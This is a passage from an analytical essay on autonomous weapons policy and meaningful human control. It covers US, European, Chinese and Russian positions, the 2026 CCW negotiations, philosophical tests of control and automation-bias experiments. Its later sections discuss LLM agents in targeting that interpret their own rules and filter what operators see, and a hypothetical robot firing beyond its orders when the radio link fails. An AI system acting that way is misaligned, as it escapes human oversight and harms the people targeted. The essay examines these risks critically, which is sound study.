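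The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves most of the choices to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate text faced "an uncertain path", and it is still unclear what became of the clause. Congress had not settled the final bill by October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which discusses another of the bill's provisions. If the clause passes, the Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the weapons testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

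The number of weapons to test is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. In the National Law Review's view, the president can create the command under existing law, though its special buying powers may need legislation. Vincent reports, however, that the command itself needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, the secretary is expected to delegate what authority he has if Congress does not act.

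The mission statement Vincent quotes covers scale, cost and speed but does not mention human judgment. The omission is not worrying in itself, since a headquarters for buying and organising drones does not write the rules for firing them. But according to the National Law Review, the army alone wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles in service by fiscal year 2028. A review that needs two rounds of approval by very senior officials suits a few unusual weapons a year. With dozens, there will be pressure to use waivers, approve whole families of weapons at once, or classify more of them as semi-autonomous.

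### Britain, Germany and France

European governments talk about human control more readily than the US government does, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) compares the submissions they made to the United Nations.

Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines them as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition weakens the promise, because a weapon no longer counts as fully autonomous once its owner judges the human involvement appropriate to the context. Britain does, however, insist that this involvement amount to meaningful human control. The Lieber Institute places Britain closer in practice to the United States than to Germany.

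Germany comes closest to requiring ultimate human control. It holds that humans must make life-and-death decisions and must keep control at all times over any weapon with autonomous functions that the law does not ban outright. But it accepts that the level of control depends on the weapon and the situation, and it counts control exercised through a weapon's design as well as during its use.

France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people exercise enough control across the weapon's life, including when they program it and define the limits of its operation. On its overnight setting, the road robot could count as partially autonomous under the French formula, because an officer has set its limits and that officer has a commander, though under the German formula it's hard to see who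 made the decision over life and death.

The European Union has little say over defence, and its AI Act excludes military systems. However, its European Defence Fund pays for weapons research only if the project keeps meaningful human control over lethal decisions.

### China and Russia

China has for years asked for a ban on a very narrow class of weapon. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to do more than people expected. A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify, so a working off switch would exclude the road robot, even on the overnight setting. China can therefore support a ban without giving up many weapons its armed forces would want.

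In its papers for the talks, Russia accepts that people should control such weapons, but wants each state to choose how. It considers existing law sufficient and opposes a binding instrument. Its policy resembles the American one in substance, though the United States has published a procedure that outsiders can hold it to.

### The draft in Geneva

These governments meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons had a mandate to agree by the end of 2026 on "elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block proposed wording.

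The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. It also said states should not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The disputed phrase included "control" for those who wanted a firm rule and "context-appropriate" for those who did not. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked whether the phrase could cover control that people exercise before the weapon selects a target.

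Early in 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will. That made it look more like a new duty. In March the American delegation rejected the words "human control" there and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By the last session, in late August and early September, the wording had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, the new word order would leave open who or what exercises it.

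The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. But Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November, had to decide the next step. Support for negotiations was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press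 report carried by WFTV.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to that idea. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the final text agrees with the news reports. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be finished by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night supporters of a treaty kept making concessions, and by about 2 a.m. they were offering to negotiate an instrument that might or might not be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. states had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

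The mandate runs for two years. According to Anews, the experts are to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expects them to clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The wording does leave room for a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States can each still block one in 2028, as they could in 2026.

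Russia did the most to block negotiations. It held up the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats described the Americans as more willing to seek a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. The United States still declined to commit to a binding protocol. China was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

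Accounts of the European position conflict. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also describes European states in general as supportive of a new protocol or open to it. In September 2025 France and Germany, but not Britain, had joined 37 other states in declaring the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Perhaps France and Germany wanted talks but were not ready to promise a binding result. That would be a retreat for Germany, since the Lieber Institute understood Germany's signature as readiness for a binding instrument.

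### The case for a binding rule, and against it

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons raise problems that the drafters of existing law did not foresee. The law of war places duties on people, and it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a weapon picks a target that no person had in mind. The Red Cross contrasts such a weapon with a bullet, whose path a soldier can predict. Many states add that the technology is spreading faster than diplomats can negotiate.

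The Lieber Institute sets out the United States' three main replies. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, through the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The second is that a fixed standard would restrict forces whose enemies accept no such limits. The third is that people already remain responsible, from the commander who sets the mission to the lawyer who reviews the weapon.

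The American point about context is strong, but it supports having different rules for different weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, more than it supports having no binding rule. The worry about enemies is a reason against limits that only one side accepts. A treaty would at least put the same limits on all its parties, though some states would stay out, others might cheat, and software is hard to inspect.

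The claim that existing law is enough is harder to reconcile with how the United States acted in the talks. If the law already required a person to control each attack, the United States would lose nothing by writing that down. It resisted the word "control" because it does not think the law requires this, and it may well be right about that, since none of the three duties expressly says that a person must approve each target. Existing law therefore cannot support the assurance that a machine will never kill unless a person decides. A government that wants to promise this must add it to its own rules, and the American directive does not contain it.

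## Arguments about whether human control can be kept

A government could write a promise of human control into its rules and still fail to keep it. The rules can put a person in front of a screen, but that person's control over the weapon depends on what the screen shows, how long they have to look at it, how many other decisions they have to make, and whether the radio works.

### Tracking and tracing

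One influential test of human control comes from the philosophy of free will. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could have responded to a strong reason to act differently, and if that process was their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing does not meet the first condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and its screens as one such process, and adapt both requirements as conditions for meaningful human control.

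Tracking means that the whole arrangement responds to the human moral reasons that matter at the time. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the road robot destroys a truck full of soldiers but would also have fired at the same truck with a family inside, it got the right result by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It scored well, but it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot that recognised army trucks by the mud on them would have the same fault.

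The arrangement must also respond when people's reasons change. If a ceasefire begins at midnight, for example, the army no longer has a reason to stop trucks. A robot that keeps shooting after that fails this condition, even if every truck it hits belongs to the enemy.

Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person who properly understood the system and the moral stakes of using it. That person need not have been able to act well at the last moment. A drunk driver cannot drive safely, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, operators have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

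On the choice and approval settings, the road robot passes the tracking test only if the operator can see who is in the truck. In daylight at 200 metres, the operator may notice children in the back and hold fire. At dusk, a truckload of soldiers and a truckload of farmers may look like the same warm blur, so the robot would fire at either with a person's approval. On the overnight setting, the robot fails the test in any light because it matches shapes and has no instructions about passengers.

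Under tracing, by contrast, even the overnight setting can pass. If the officer knew that the software could not tell army trucks from farm trucks and switched it on anyway, a farmer's death traces back to the officer. If the manufacturer hid the weakness, the death traces back to the manufacturer. Someone can likewise answer for laying a landmine, even though the mine responds to nobody's reasons.

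Neither condition amounts to ultimate human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to follow the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator's, so a machine perceptive enough to spare the family could in principle pass with nobody watching. However, they concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking test because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood (2026) disputes this conclusion.

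### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already asked what happens when tracing fails. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same for that reason would face a war crimes charge.

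Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be blamed for a death. The programmers built the machine to make its own choices, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to blame them or the commander who sent it for a particular choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because killing people without that treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Others call this lack of anyone to blame the "responsibility gap".

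Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than its title suggests. It concerns machines that form their own aims and learn from experience, and he thinks weapons that only pursue a target after launch raise no new ethical questions. The road robot compares shapes with a profile that people chose, so someone can usually be held responsible for what it does. There could be no one to hold responsible if the software kept learning on the road and by October was firing at things its testers had not expected in June.

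Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooks a solution. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, and call this "blank check" responsibility. The relatives would then know who is responsible, but the arrangement wouldn't give anyone control over the machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant knowledge and control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

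### Time, workload and error

Even a conscientious operator has practical limits. All the numbers here are illustrative.

The first difficulty is time. An attack drone 800 metres from the robot, closing at 40 metres per second, arrives in 20 seconds. If the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 10 to work out whether the drone is hostile and 2 to approve the shot, the gun has 3 seconds left to hit it. The operator would have no time to decide separately about a second drone close behind. Detecting the drone at 1,600 metres would double the time until it arrives, while a drone twice as fast would halve it.

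A truck moving at 10 metres per second, by contrast, takes 80 seconds to cover the same 800 metres, and if the operator hesitates too long, the usual result is that the truck gets past. Operators have the least time against incoming drones and missiles, which generally have nobody aboard. The case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person is therefore strongest where the shot is least likely to kill someone.

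Workload limits human control even when no single decision is urgent. A person who needs 30 seconds per proposal can review at most 120 an hour without a break. If each robot proposes 20 targets an hour, one operator can handle six robots. With fifteen robots, the operator would receive 300 proposals an hour and have to leave 180 unreviewed or spend only 12 seconds on each. Unreviewed proposals lapse in an approval system, but in a veto system the robots attack those targets without anyone having examined them. The road robot's veto setting has a countdown of only ten seconds, so an operator who needs 30 could not finish reviewing even one truck.

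If the software proposes N attacks, of which a share e are wrong, and the person catches a share d of the wrong ones, then N × e × (1 − d) wrong attacks get through.

| Proposals (N) | Share wrong (e) | Share of errors caught (d) | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |

With the same software, an operator who catches nine errors in ten lets through a fifth as many wrong attacks as one who catches half. In the third row, the software is ten times more accurate, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten. Almost as many wrong attacks get through as when a vigilant operator uses the worse software. A manufacturer that reports only the software's accuracy therefore leaves out how many errors the operator catches, which experiments can measure.

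Even a vigilant operator cannot catch errors that the available sensors don't reveal. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong proposals in the first row concern farm trucks that look exactly like army trucks on the thermal camera. An operator who has only that camera and approves everything that looks like an army truck will miss all 40, so d cannot exceed 0.6. More training would not help, but a second camera or a call to the village might.

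### When the radio link fails

All of this assumes that the operator can communicate with the robot. Hills and weather break radio links, and enemies jam them, so a designer has to decide beforehand what the robot does if it loses contact.

A robot guarding a road can hold fire when it loses contact with its operator. This keeps the decision to kill with a person, but it leaves the road open, and an enemy who knows the rule can use a jammer to stop the robot from firing. The robot also becomes easier to destroy or capture.

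A jammed robot can withdraw, but it then has to find its own way back, perhaps past the soldiers who are jamming it, and it might lead them to the cellar. Software would choose the route, though not whom to kill.

Alternatively, the gun can continue alone, which amounts to switching to the overnight setting when the operator cannot object. This keeps the road closed, but the gun cannot receive updates about a ceasefire or a column of refugees.

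The designer also needs a rule for when the link drops after the operator approves a shot but before the gun fires. Ultimate human control requires that a person both choose the target and be able to stop the attack, so the approval has to expire when the link drops. The designer could still let the robot shoot at incoming drones while the link is down, since this need not put anyone's life at stake, provided that the gun cannot mistake a person for a drone and its bullets have somewhere safe to land.

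*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional story about an unarmed robot to argue for continuing. The robot is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery, under orders to stay hidden and to report any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The robot asks for guidance, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour. The commander receives the notification when the robot is partway along the detour, and approves.

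This seems right for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could kill the patient. But the commander could still have turned the robot around when the message arrived. Suppose the road robot has orders to fire only at six-wheeled trucks, and during a radio silence it fires at a four-wheeled one because that appears to serve the same purpose. The commander might approve the shot ten minutes later, but the robot would already have fired on the people in the truck.

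### Speed against control

These limits lead to a general argument against the promise. Armies want autonomy because machines react faster than people, handle more information and keep working without a communications link. Autonomy is therefore most useful where a person cannot keep up, and requiring a person's approval there removes the advantage the army wanted. Hepworth and colleagues call it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them to suit human control.

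The manager of an American army programme for robotic forces was quick to tell Sparrow, who had contacted him, that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow accepted that this would avoid the problem he had raised in the short to medium term. But he expected the pressures that had produced the robots to remove this person too, because battles keep getting faster and a human operator would eventually become a handicap.

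The reply is that an army can change how it uses the machine instead of removing the person. It can assign fewer robots to each operator, put sensors further up the road so that warnings come earlier, or restrict what the software may propose. In the last row of the table, tighter limits cut proposals from 1,000 to 200. The operator still catches only half the errors, but wrong attacks fall to 10, the same number as when an operator catches nine in ten errors among 1,000 proposals.

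Keeping control this way also reduces the number of correct proposals, from 900 to 180. That reduction will matter to an army that is losing a war, but how much depends on the task. A ship that waits for an operator may sink, while a robot guarding a road will let some trucks through, and commanders have accepted such losses for as long as they have had rules about whom to shoot. The argument from speed is therefore good against a rule that covers every weapon, but much weaker against one that covers only weapons aimed at people.

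### Control through limits set beforehand

Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, denies that a person has to be present. He thinks that requiring human control over each attack would in effect ban autonomous weapons, including missile defences. In his view, human control matters in the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and not in the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

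Wood's case rests on how far people can limit in advance what a weapon does. A weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour cannot keep searching for targets all week. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night when farmers are at home. They could also require several sensors to agree before it fires, or program it never to attack anything with certain markings.

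Wood rejects the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat. He sets the temperature in his office, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to that reason, but it is still under his control, and the failure is his. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls it, though criminally badly. Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if a competent user can reasonably foresee what it will do and limit it accordingly.

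By contrast, relying on software that recommends targets can be "will-offloading". An operator who simply defers to the software has stopped making moral choices, even though no shot is fired without that operator's approval. This is a serious challenge to the view that control means approval. An officer who spends an afternoon learning who uses the road, and then sets narrow limits, may have thought harder about killing than an operator who presses a button a hundred times an hour.

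Wood's argument applies only if users act in good faith, the weapon's use is narrowly limited in time and place, and the weapon does not learn in the field. He argues that lack of control is the wrong objection to autonomous weapons, without claiming that they are desirable. The overnight setting would probably fail his test, because farmers and soldiers drive similar trucks on the village road. He would blame the officer for using the robot there.

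Wood's examples show that someone can be responsible for a weapon after letting go of it, which is close to tracing. They don't show that the weapon will respond when the facts change. Wood compares the user of an autonomous weapon to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. That soldier has just looked at the building, and the grenade explodes within seconds, whereas the officer deciding at dusk has to account for a family that decides to flee at two in the morning. Wood acknowledges that precautions must grow with distance and time, but no precaution taken at dusk can cancel an attack later in the night. His argument works best where the facts are very unlikely to change, such as when the weapon is used against tanks in empty country for an hour, but even there it does not establish ultimate human control.

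### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the standard of meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. A human commander would give a robot a purpose and limits, and tell it when to report back. The robot would make its own decisions within those instructions, and could divide the task among other machines.

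They argue that armies already work this way. Nobody watches a lieutenant through a camera, but the army still holds people responsible through orders, training and the chain of command. They deny there is a responsibility gap, because people make the decisions that lead to a robot's deployment. A force that depends on constant supervision also gives its enemy a radio link to attack.

But an army can delegate to a lieutenant because a lieutenant can recognise a surrender that nobody described in advance, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they substitute the commander's confidence in the robot's performance. That confidence may be enough for choosing a route, but for killing people it leaves out the subordinate's own conscience and liability, which provide much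 of the restraint when the commander is absent.

The evidence is also thin. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could meet several principles of mission command, including following a commander's intent and showing disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these answers to "yes", with some qualifications, based partly on the ambulance story. But they wrote that story themselves, and they had the robot interpret its orders correctly. They also list communication between robot and commander as a basic requirement, although unreliable communication is one of their main reasons for giving up control.

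Their proposal could still improve how armies give orders to robots that carry supplies or wounded soldiers. For the road robot, the order "stop the enemy using this road until dawn" is the same as the overnight setting, except that it leaves more to the software.

### Software that interprets its orders

The arguments of Wood and of Hepworth and colleagues both depend on the machine staying within what a person intended. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that a new kind of software undermines this: agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, and checks whether it has succeeded. She is concerned with agents that combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle, and whose output helps determine who is attacked.

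Four features make these agents useful. They take the initiative, for example by sending a drone for another look without asking anyone. They interpret messy material, such as a camera feed that shows four vehicles and a patrol report that mentions a "small convoy". They set their own intermediate goals, and they remember earlier events and adjust to them. A commander could tell the agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the agent could search every available feed for clothing of the right colour.

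The same features take decisions away from people. An agent that remembers that tree shade changed a vehicle's colour may accept a lower level of confidence the next time. It may also decide when a case is doubtful enough to need a human. Davidovic points out that even if programmers write a rule for that, the language model may be left to interpret it. This is a problem for Wood's policy loop, which assumes that the weapon follows its rules mechanically. It is a bigger problem for meaningful human command, because translating a commander's intent into smaller tasks is exactly the kind of interpretation that worries Davidovic.

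She proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgment must be a real part of the explanation of why an attack happened. Having a person make the last decision may not meet that minimum. She compares the operator to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the officer left out explains the mistake.

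Human judgment during design and testing does not satisfy her either, because the agent's changing plans and memory put too much distance between the developers' intentions and the outcome. Live supervision fails because the agent makes so many small decisions that only another AI system could follow them. A person supervising that second system would be judging whether it works properly, not whether a truck is a lawful target.

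One weakness of the prosecutor comparison is that commanders have always relied on subordinates to decide what to pass on, and few would say those commanders exercised no judgment. Davidovic could answer that people did this filtering and could be questioned about it afterwards. Her argument also depends on the operator having no independent view. An operator who can see the truck through an ordinary camera has some evidence that the agent did not select. If the operator receives only a dot on a map, labelled "army truck, high confidence", there is no such evidence, and even a careful operator will miss errors that the agent has hidden.

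It is unclear how common such agents are in targeting. Davidovic illustrates their job with Lattice, a battle management system made by the American company Anduril, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language-model agent. But she cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit then announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

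Davidovic thinks these agents cannot justifiably do such work in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends testing them more realistically, using safeguards that no language model interprets, and no longer treating a final human signature as the main protection. On the road robot, such a safeguard could be a physical switch in the firing circuit that only the operator can close. The switch would ensure that the robot could not fire without the operator, but it would not help the operator find out what the agent had left off the screen.

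## Experiments on people who approve or veto lethal recommendations

Researchers can measure how often an operator catches the software's mistakes. In the basic experiment, a person judges whether a target is an enemy, a machine gives advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers count how often the person follows it.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as firing at a farm truck because the screen labels it an army truck, and errors of omission, such as missing an army truck because the software raised no alarm. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

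These errors are hard to count because an operator who approves a wrong proposal may have been swayed by the software or may have made the same mistake without it. Some experimenters therefore ask for a judgment both before and after showing the advice.

### A robot that guessed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Each person saw eight grey pictures of possible destinations for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the person answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Everyone did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

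The robot randomly disagreed with the person half the time, whether or not the person was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the person's. Participants did not find out during the task whether they or the robot had been correct.

| | In the laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
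| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Some of these reversals corrected a wrong first answer. The averages suggest that the students gave up roughly half of their correct identifications when the robot disagreed. They also kept nearly all the mistakes that the robot shared, so by this estimate they rejected only about a third of its wrong identifications. The same calculation suggests that the online volunteers gave up about 70 percent of their correct answers. This second estimate is unreliable, because the calculation also implies that the volunteers abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

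People were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. In both experiments, people who first said "enemy" had a little over twice the odds of then deciding not to fire the missile as people who first said "civilian" had of deciding to fire it. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how readily people moved from sparing a target to firing at it.

"Overtrust" may also be a slightly harsh word for this. The participants' average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who didn't. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring isn't foolish if you can barely remember a symbol and your partner says it was programmed to process images. But the participants were right about 70% of the time, so a competent partner would have disagreed with them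 much less often than the robot did. It disagreed half the time, and few of them seem to have taken that as a warning.

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting. One difference matters a lot for the road robot, whose operator can look at the truck again. Participants in the experiment could look again only at a picture that no longer showed the deciding symbol.

### When the evidence stays on the screen

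Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, used a task much closer to that of the operator in the cellar. In 2024, 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played gunners in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, with a camera, a screen and a mouse to fire a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers carrying either a gun or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In some clips, labels like those of real recognition software named the objects on the screen, correctly or incorrectly. Other clips had no labels.

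Overall, the labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more. A rough calculation from the published coefficients for the first set of clips, at the higher resolution, suggests that the cadets decided correctly in about nine out of ten scenes with a rifle but only about three out of ten with a camera, so they seem to have shot many people who were holding cameras.

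With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error for those same clips, correct labels could have cut the odds of a right decision by about a third, or raised them by half, compared with the average clip. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and suspect that some ignored the labels as a result. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and people followed it anyway.

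In another experiment, only a minority of people followed the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. People then received advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, the three features were visible enough for people to check the advice against a guide.

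When an algorithm gave wrong advice in those rounds, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3). Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (4.4 to 12.1). The study's smaller figures, 9.0 and 3.9 percent, are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which the algorithm was right.

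Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the algorithm, and to count keeping a correct answer as rejecting correct advice. With 702 members of the public, five easier rounds each and an algorithm in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with an algorithm, whether or not the person already agreed with it, and the analysis covers 1,592. Including trials with prior agreement would also make the automation bias figures understate how many correct judgments people gave up, because someone who had already made the algorithm's mistake had no correct judgment to give up.

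People followed the machine most when they had to rely on memory and less when they could check an aircraft against a guide. When they could watch a stranger's hands for 20 seconds, the machine had no detectable effect on their decisions. People may rely on the machine more when they have less evidence of their own, though the three experiments also differ in many other ways. If so, the road robot's operator would judge fairly independently in daylight but rely heavily on the software at dusk, when the operator is least able to correct it.

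### Whether military training helps

Kahn and colleagues take the gap between the cadets and the public as a sign that military education and exposure to AI can improve judgment, though they say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in ways other than training. The 236 cadets were all taking one compulsory course at an American academy and were surveyed in May 2025. The public sample was made up of people aged 25 or younger who had been to university, surveyed in nine countries in 2022.

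The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public and the 50 percent expected from guessing. Taking advice is hardly a bias in people who cannot tell the aircraft apart. The gap between the groups in following bad advice did remain after adjusting for practice scores, trust in AI, knowledge of AI, sex and age. But in that analysis, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow bad advice. This makes it hard to attribute the gap specifically to West Point's teaching about AI, and the cadets may simply have taken a military exercise more seriously.

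The public sample came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia did the aircraft task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make some operators more prone to automation bias. The comparison with West Point neither confirms nor refutes this pattern, because it tested for a linear relationship and could have missed a curved one.

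The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on, although both advisers were wrong equally often. Kahn and colleagues regard this difference as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But the result could worry a buyer of armed robots, because a confident sales brochure could influence a careful officer as much as a real test report.

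Belgian research gives less reason to think that military people resist bad advice. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, cadets and serving officers played drone operators and decided whether to bomb a position, either alone or with suggestions from an AI. Although some of the suggestions were obviously wrong, participants were more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choice with the AI's help than alone.

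Testing whether training works would require training a randomly chosen half of a group of operators and comparing them with the other half. Comparing people who joined an army with people who did not cannot show whether training caused any difference between them.

### Responsibility and time pressure

The drone task comes from *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), which tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The screen shows a grid of 2,500 squares, like a radar display. A hundred grey squares each represent a group of ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the rounds one white square represents an enemy. If the cadet leaves the enemy alone, five allied soldiers die. Attacking kills the enemy but may also kill allies who are too close. The cadets decided whether to attack with no help, with information about the enemy and the risk, or with a recommendation.

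Salatino and colleagues used two measures of how much the cadets felt in charge. They asked the cadets how responsible they felt, and they had them estimate the time between pressing a key and seeing the result. People tend to perceive that interval as shorter when they have acted deliberately, so the estimate measures the feeling indirectly and is harder to adjust to make a good impression.

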